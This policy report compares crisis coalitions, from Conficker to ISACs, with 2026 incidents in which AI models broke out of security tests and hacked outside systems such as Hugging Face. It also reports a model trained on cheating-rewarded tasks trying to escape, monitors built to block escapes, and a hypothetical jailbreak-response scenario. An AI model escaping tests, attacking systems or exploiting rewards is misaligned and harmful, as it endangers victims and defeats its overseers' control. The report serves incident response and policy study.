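Inside a single company, managers can order a halt. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI switched off the test during which the attack had occurred and, by July 25, had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader halt, from September 20 to October 1, to training and evaluation of the company's most capable models after one of them had gained limited internet access. The company now has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

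Anthropic also paused its hacking tests, and it stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. When it restarted, a new monitor could block an escape attempt by a model, end the task and alert a person.

A company's halt order doesn't apply to its competitors. In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the field, which it thinks requires coordination between industry and government that outsiders can verify. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for such coordination. A company that pauses alone bears the whole delay, while its competitors can keep training, so the free-rider problem applies to pauses as well as to information.

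Anthropic did use its position as a customer to change practices at other organizations. It asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to keeping the machines offline by default, confirming this before each test, telling the model explicitly which systems it may attack, and watching the test as it runs. An evaluator that works for several developers may find it easier to adopt these rules for all of them. Irregular was also writing a paper on safe testing. OpenAI agreed to take part and promised to convene other laboratories, evaluators and national AI institutes to discuss common practices.

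### Channels for warning others

| Channel | Who warns whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement**, 2025 | Member developers warn one another | None published |
| **Paris Call**, November 2026 | Signatory companies and countries share alerts | None |
| **US-China incident channel**, announced September 2026 | The two governments warn each other | None published |
| **California's SB 53**, since January 2026 | Developers report to the state | 15 days |
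| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue report to the state | 72 hours |

The Frontier Model Forum, in the first row, is the only entry designed mainly for rivals. It is an industry body whose members include all four developers whose models broke in. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is roughly what an ISAC does, within the same antitrust limits. Its exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell how much it did in July. In their public accounts, Anthropic says OpenAI's post prompted its review, and OpenAI and Meta say they heard from Irregular.

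Fewer of the relevant companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) lists ten corporate signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. Signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no common threshold for seriousness. The threshold matters because Google had judged its own incidents that summer too minor to announce.

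The channel between Washington and Beijing followed a summit in September. It could help if a model from one country got into systems in the other, but a developer would first have to tell its own government.

Of the five, only the state laws carry penalties. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to Google's incidents, Google would have had to report to the state by about the middle of August, a month before the public found out. But SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, or of a model that deceives its own developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely, so most of the summer's break-ins probably don't qualify. The reports also go to the state's emergency office instead of to competitors, who would need a warning soonest. And no deadline helps while a developer is unaware of an incident, as Anthropic was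 for about seven months after the one in January.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

Unlike a bank that warns its ISAC it was attacked, an AI developer in these cases has to report that its own model attacked somebody else. The 2015 Act protects companies that share evidence of an attack, but it wouldn't excuse the attack itself. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, helped OpenAI by saying he saw no malicious intent, but another victim might have sued.

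Disclosure also reveals what a developer has built. OpenAI had to acknowledge an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic had to acknowledge an internal model about as capable as Mythos 5. This shows competitors how far along a company is, and it may also draw in the government. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to shut off two models after officials reportedly heard of a way around their safeguards, which gave developers reason to be careful about volunteering bad news.

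The need to protect victims also limits sharing. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of one attack but withheld others to protect the organizations involved. A full record of a break-in can contain stolen credentials and show how to repeat it.

Rivalry affects what companies do publish. In its July post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for its openness, then listed how its own incidents differed, with nearly all the differences in its favor. For instance, it said its models had used access that had been left open, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. Both statements were accurate, but readers could conclude that the problem was mainly OpenAI's. Six weeks later, Anthropic described misalignment in its own models.

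Going public probably got easier after the first company had done it. OpenAI took most of the criticism, and when Meta confirmed its own incident two weeks later, it could present the incident as similar to those that others had already reported. Companies also had a reason not to keep quiet, since a newspaper might report the incident first.

Outsiders still wanted more detail. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that OpenAI should publish far more so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Later research at Anthropic supports her view, since researchers there used what OpenAI had published to build a simulation that drew on the Hugging Face attack. They then tested Claude models in it. A model that they had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating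 tried to break out and attack other systems, and none of the publicly available models they tested behaved as badly.

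## What the cases share, and what follows for AI incidents

The tables compare the eight cases, first by how each began and then by how it went.

| Case | Trigger | Warning time | Who held the remedy | Prior ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disaster relief groups** | Fire, flood or earthquake | None to a few days | Neighbors for rescue, agencies for power and water | Strong, through clubs and neighborhoods |
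| **Conficker Working Group** | A worm that took orders through new domains every day | Three weeks before version C's lists took effect | Registries for blocking, owners for cleanup | Strong |
| **Log4Shell** | A published flaw | 15 days for Apache, none for most others | Thousands of vendors and users | Weak |
| **ISACs** | None, since members join in advance | Days or weeks for the banks hit later in 2012 | Each member | Built up at meetings, within one industry |
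| **Glasswing** | An unreleased model that finds flaws | About five months before a comparable open model | Partners for their own code, maintainers for open source | Business ties, with members chosen by Anthropic |
| **Open-source coalitions** | A flood of AI-found flaws | About a year of complaints from maintainers | Maintainers, then users | Partial, through the Linux Foundation |
| **PHP emergency** | Two flaws that audits turned up | Ten weeks | PHP's developers, distributors and hosting companies | Partial, with gaps filled by OpenAI and Wiz |
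| **AI models as intruders** | Break-ins during security tests | None | The models' developers and testers | Weak, apart from a shared contractor |

| Case | Decision rule | Containment | Remediation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disaster relief groups** | Whoever stepped forward led | Survivors rescued most of those saved | Short-term relief, with rebuilding left to others | Most dissolved within days or months |
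| **Conficker Working Group** | Consensus | Held versions A and B after March 2009, but C received an update | Nearly a million machines still infected after six years | Quiet by May 2009, though blocking went on for years |
| **Log4Shell** | Each organization decided for itself | Fewer known attacks than experts feared | 10% of downloads still vulnerable after five years | Faded |
| **ISACs** | Staff apply rules that members accept | Helped banks in 2012, though the attacks lasted eight months | Left to each member | Permanent, but the states' center lost most of its members |
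| **Glasswing** | Anthropic decides, within limits the government sets | Kept the model from the public | Quick in partners' code, slow in open source | Became the top tier of a customer program |
| **Open-source coalitions** | Each has its own leadership | Too early to judge | Athena wrote over 2,000 patches, and Akrites has published no count | Still running |
| **PHP emergency** | PHP's team by consensus, others by voluntary embargo | No mass exploitation reported in the first days | Large hosts patched within a day or so, but perhaps half of vulnerable systems never will | Further patches in November |
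| **AI models as intruders** | Each company for itself | Developers stopped their own tests | Irregular fixed its tests | No lasting joint group |

Remediation lagged behind containment in most cases where both are known. The other columns vary more, so most supposed causes of success have at least one counterexample.

### Conditions that helped

Members of the Conficker group gave much of the credit to existing relationships, and relief groups also grew out of clubs and friendships. But strangers built the public list of products affected by Log4Shell, and it worked because anyone could test an entry without trusting whoever had added it. Knowing each other therefore seems to matter most when people have to keep a secret or can't check what they hear. A rival can confirm a way around an AI model's safeguards in minutes by trying it, so whoever shares it only has to trust the rival not to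 pass it on.

A control point held by a few parties explains how a threat is contained better than it explains why defenders form groups. Three companies could block every domain that Conficker's first version used, and they volunteered at a single meeting. Nobody held such a position against Log4Shell, yet thousands of people cooperated, though they had to patch one system at a time. A control point can also be used to stop defenders, as when one government order cut Anthropic's partners off from its newest model.

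The effect of a visible common threat is less clear than participants suggest. A known PHP exploit brought close to 100 organizations together. But after OpenAI publicly announced on July 21 that a model had broken out of a test, the four developers whose models had broken out of tests did not form a group. Each reviewed its own records, just as Log4Shell's defenders had each searched their own systems. A visible threat gives a company a reason to act, but the company needs partners only if it can't do the work alone.

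Conficker's defenders moved their data to Georgia Tech because members didn't want a competitor to hold what amounted to a list of potential customers. A neutral host isn't always necessary, though. Glasswing had none, and Google joined even though it sells a model that competes with Anthropic's. Google could keep most of what it found in its own code private, so it had less to fear from Anthropic. Neutrality isn't sufficient either, since the US government had no product to sell and few participants sent anything to its free exchange for threat indicators.

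The best test of whether a deadline speeds up repairs comes from PHP, where one team faced related problems with and without one. Its developers worked on the memory problem on and off for months after the 2024 audit, then finished the repairs in ten weeks once outsiders had reported an attack. That report also proved that the danger was real, so the deadline can't be the only reason they sped up. Anthropic set a 90-day limit on its reports to open-source maintainers, but most of the flaws it reported by May were probably still open in November, because the volunteers had no more time than before.

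Money mattered more than legal protection. FireEye stopped blocking the Srizbi botnet after about two weeks because it couldn't pay for the domains, and ICANN's waiver removed that cost for Conficker three months later. Legal protection came too late to explain most of the early cooperation, since the first ISACs and the Conficker group both predate the 2015 Act. Companies using the government's exchange sent little information even though the Act protected them. Legal protection probably matters more to a company that already wants to share but has hesitant lawyers.

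### Limits that recurred

Cleanup usually fell to people outside the coalition. Mozilla and DreamHost are exceptions because they could repair software they maintained or ran. Elsewhere, a coalition that prepares patches faster can shift the problem to whoever installs them. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused recent outages. Banks have some interest in blaming outages on patches, but the complaint is plausible. Installing an update overnight may break a bank's payment system, but testing it for two weeks leaves the bank exposed in the meantime.

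Paying defenders lets them work more hours, but it doesn't help much with fatigue if the emergencies keep coming. The Conficker volunteers worked nights until they burned out, while PHP's paid developers lasted the ten weeks. But the staff who handled Log4Shell were mostly on salaries, and the Cyber Safety Review Board still worried that burnout would drive people from the profession.

Nobody in the Conficker group could assign work, so long jobs never started. Glasswing avoided this problem by having each partner repair its own products, which the partner already wanted to do. Akrites requires members to lend engineers, which comes closer to assigning work than the Conficker group did. It isn't yet clear whether a bank will keep lending good engineers in a year with few incidents.

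It is hard for a private group to grow without risking leaks. The Conficker list grew to at least 300 people, some of whom feared that the worm's author was among them, and two of the three PHP breaches came from inside the group. Log4Shell's product list could grow without that risk because it was public from the start. The private list of Linux distributors has kept embargoes of about two weeks, which suggests that a short embargo among a fixed set of people can still work. PHP's embargo was five times as long and covered close to 100 organizations.

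Commercial motives can help or hinder defenders. Competing firms quarreled over the data on Conficker's victims, and Chainguard's early release of repaired PHP builds also advertised its product. After Log4Shell, however, security firms raced to publish free advice, partly to win customers. Rivalry seems to help when companies gain by giving information away and to hurt when they gain by having it first.

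### The coalitions that never formed

These comparisons have a selection problem. Researchers and journalists mostly record the groups that formed, and participants write the most about those they are proud of. When nobody organized against a threat, there are no mailing lists or lessons-learned reports to study.

The Conficker members' stories about friendship can't show that friendship was why their group formed, because nobody knows how often security experts already know one another in a crisis, whether or not a coalition follows. If they did in nine out of ten crises, to use an invented figure, there would be a 53% chance that all six coalitions consisted of acquaintances, even if acquaintance had no effect on whether a group formed.

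A few near misses are on record. Srizbi and Conficker are the closest to a matched pair, since both botnets computed new domains and Microsoft and Verisign helped against both. The effort against Srizbi ran out of money, while the one against Conficker, which had fees waived, held for more than a year. The fee waiver wasn't the only difference, because Conficker alarmed people more and its defenders had already seen the Srizbi effort fail. One member of the Conficker coalition thought the Zeus botnet had grown because everyone was busy. If so, the work on Conficker kept a coalition from forming against Zeus. Google's seven weeks of silence in 2026 are known only because a newspaper found out.

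A fairer study would start from a list of threats and then check which ones led defenders to form a coalition. CISA publishes yearly lists of the most exploited vulnerabilities, and a few years of them would give dozens of cases, most presumably without a coalition. Even that sample would miss threats that defenders stopped before attackers used them much.

### The AI-ISAC

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about threats to AI security across critical industries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the White House's cyber office, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, and Homeland Security. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

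The case for it is stronger than the ISACs' overall record suggests. Jailbreaks resemble the bank attacks of 2012, because a method that beats one company's model is worth trying on the next. Only a handful of companies develop the strongest closed models, and each has staff who could act on a warning the same day. The group would be small enough for everyone to notice a member that never contributed.

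The plan's weakness is its wider audience. Thousands of hospitals and utilities can do little with the details of a jailbreak, and any of them could leak it. They need to know which products to update and what attacks to expect. That suggests two circles, with developers exchanging details in the inner one and the existing ISACs passing on the parts that others can use. IT-ISAC, the technology companies' own center, made a related argument in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

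A government role has been a harder problem since the June order that made Anthropic shut off two models, reportedly because of a jailbreak. A developer that reports a jailbreak of its own model to a center with government staff could face a similar order. A rule limiting how officials may use the reports would address this, but if the rule is only an executive agency's promise, a later administration could drop it.

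In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo on the center was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". He wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't build a parallel group later. By early December the government had apparently still not opened the center, and parallel groups had multiplied. The AI developers already had their Frontier Model Forum agreement, and the White House had launched Gold Eagle. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure companies formed an alliance in May that wants to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

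CISA, which would probably have to run the center, has also lost standing. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (CyberScoop, 2026) covers an August report that called for the government to recognize AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA in the lead. By November the White House had an AI task force, and CISA was absent from public discussions of it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026), experts say the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result.

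### CISA's playbook and the new task force

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025 is less ambitious but already in place. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance for AI developers, providers and users on voluntarily sharing security information with the agency and its partners. They share it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which companies also used to send CISA early analyses of Log4Shell. CISA drafted the playbook after running two simulated AI incidents with companies in 2024. Such exercises are a cheap way to build the kind of contacts that ICANN lacked when it had to find a hundred country registries in three weeks.

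Its weakness is that information goes to an agency first and reaches rivals only if the agency passes it on. US officials took more information from the Conficker volunteers than they shared, and in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute waited six days before telling OpenAI what its model had done. The warnings known to have reached AI developers that summer came from a public post, a victim, a contractor and the institute. None is known to have gone through the playbook's channel, which remains voluntary.

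Legal protection for companies has also weakened. CISA used to consult industry through a council that gave participants liability protection. In February, the think tank FDD (2026) urged the government to explain how protections under the council's planned replacement, then called ANCHOR, would compare. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA had set up the replacement by early July. Its charter omits the liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. If Congress lets the 2015 Act expire on December 11, companies will lose that law's protections too.

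The White House task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, is building a third channel. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to create a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, but they discussed no new rules at their first official meeting. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120 days end on February 12, 2027. It also commissioned a risk report covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

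On November 12 the task force discussed national reporting standards but announced no mandate (Campus Technology, *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting*, 2026). Members also discussed letting infrastructure companies describe attacks without fear of legal consequences (The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). For their part, six AI firms signed an accord in September that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

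All of this sends warnings to officials. The responses to Conficker and PHP depended on warnings reaching other companies, and nothing published so far obliges the government to forward the ones it receives. The public may not hear about incidents either. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found in September that the administration's separate framework for advanced models had no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause. A week later, OpenAI published its own framework, which covers unauthorized actions by its models even when they cause no harm.

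Developers may be getting more careful about what they write down. Linford's newsletter reported in mid-November that California had sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents. If the state relied on OpenAI's own incident reports, other developers will have noticed that their reports could be used against them too.

### Two academic proposals

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that jailbreaks often transfer between companies' models. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a promise from companies not to sue researchers who report in good faith, and a shared body that sends each report to every developer it affects. The cases best support the shared body. Irregular played that role by accident in July 2026, when it could alert all the developers it worked for as a contractor, but no shared body for all developers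 seems to exist yet. There has been some progress towards standard reporting, since Glasswing's members began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks in June.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify other developers, who would then pause related work too. All of them would resume once safeguards are adequate. The paper considers four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty, and names antitrust law as a main obstacle. In one version a single auditor tests several companies' models, which again resembles Irregular's position.

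The cases offer less support for this proposal. Conficker's registries gave up a few worthless domain names, whereas a developer that pauses loses weeks to its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their own models in 2026, but no developer is known to have paused because of a promise to a rival.

### A hypothetical first 72 hours

The following scenario is hypothetical. At nine on a Tuesday morning in January 2027, an outside researcher shows laboratory A that a certain way of wording requests gets past the safeguards on its best public model, which then writes working exploits for anyone who uses it. The same wording works on closed models from two rivals, B and C, and on an open-weight model from a Chinese company, D.

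In the first six hours, A confirms the flaw, starts filtering for it, and searches its records for anyone who has already used it. Its security chief phones the security chiefs of B and C. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to call at once, because the two companies there took four days after the first disclosure to combine their evidence. Conficker is a reason to have phone numbers that somebody has checked. A tells few people and doesn't call its customers yet, for the reason the PHP group learned.

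Around noon, A's lawyers want to know what it may send. The examples and the filter rule are technical, and the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing such information was unlikely to be a problem. It is less clear that the 2015 Act applies, even if Congress has renewed it. The Act covers ways of defeating controls that protect an information system. A safeguard that stops a model from helping hackers protects other people's systems, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it counts. A removes users' personal details and leaves out prices, release plans and anything about its unreleased models. A, B and C should each decide alone whether to take their models offline, since competitors who jointly withdraw products invite an antitrust suit. The ISACs' experience supports sharing under these limits, though that experience is mostly with attacks on members rather than flaws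 in their products.

On Tuesday night the three companies need somewhere to put the examples and variants their engineers are finding. Georgia Tech's role in the response to Conficker is a reason to choose a host that sells no competing model, perhaps a university or CERT/CC, which already runs software for this. The host holds only these test cases. Each company keeps its own user records, because sharing them would reveal its customers to the others.

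On Wednesday they have to decide when to publish. Suppose each of the three independently has an 80% chance of a working fix by Friday morning. The chance that all three are ready is only 51%, so if they wait for everyone, they will miss Friday about half the time. Publishing details of a flaw that C hasn't fixed would hurt C's users, but without a deadline, each would probably be less likely to finish by Friday. A workable compromise is to make Friday the default, allow one short extension, and name one person to settle disputes. They should also write down what would end the secrecy early, such as an outsider successfully attacking any of the models. PHP's notice was vague on this point, which left room for the dispute with Chainguard.

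B wants to tell the government, and nobody can reasonably forbid that. New York's 72-hour reporting period may already have begun if the lawyers decide that this is a critical safety incident. The June order supports a modest rule that members tell each other before calling officials, so that A doesn't first learn about the call from a letter shutting off its model.

Deciding when to tell D is difficult. Its model's weights are already on thousands of computers, so D can repair the next version but not those copies. It is unclear whether China's two-day reporting rule covers jailbreaks, but if it does, telling D on Tuesday could give the Chinese government the method before B and C had fixed their models. Excluding Chinese companies also carries a risk, because an engineer in China warned Apache about Log4Shell, and exclusion makes similar warnings less likely. Calling D on Thursday, a day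 before publication, gives it some time without putting the others at much risk. None of the cases closely tests this choice.

On Friday morning the companies publish the filter rule and a plain description for the businesses that build on their models, but hold back the examples. The group should then disband when it meets a condition it wrote down on Tuesday, such as all three models blocking the shared test cases for a week. The Conficker Working Group never agreed on such a condition. Someone with a budget needs to take responsibility for the remaining problems, mainly the copies of D's model and the customers who haven't updated. The closest supporting example for that step is Finland, where the regulator, response team and internet providers had been notifying owners of infected computers for years before Conficker appeared.
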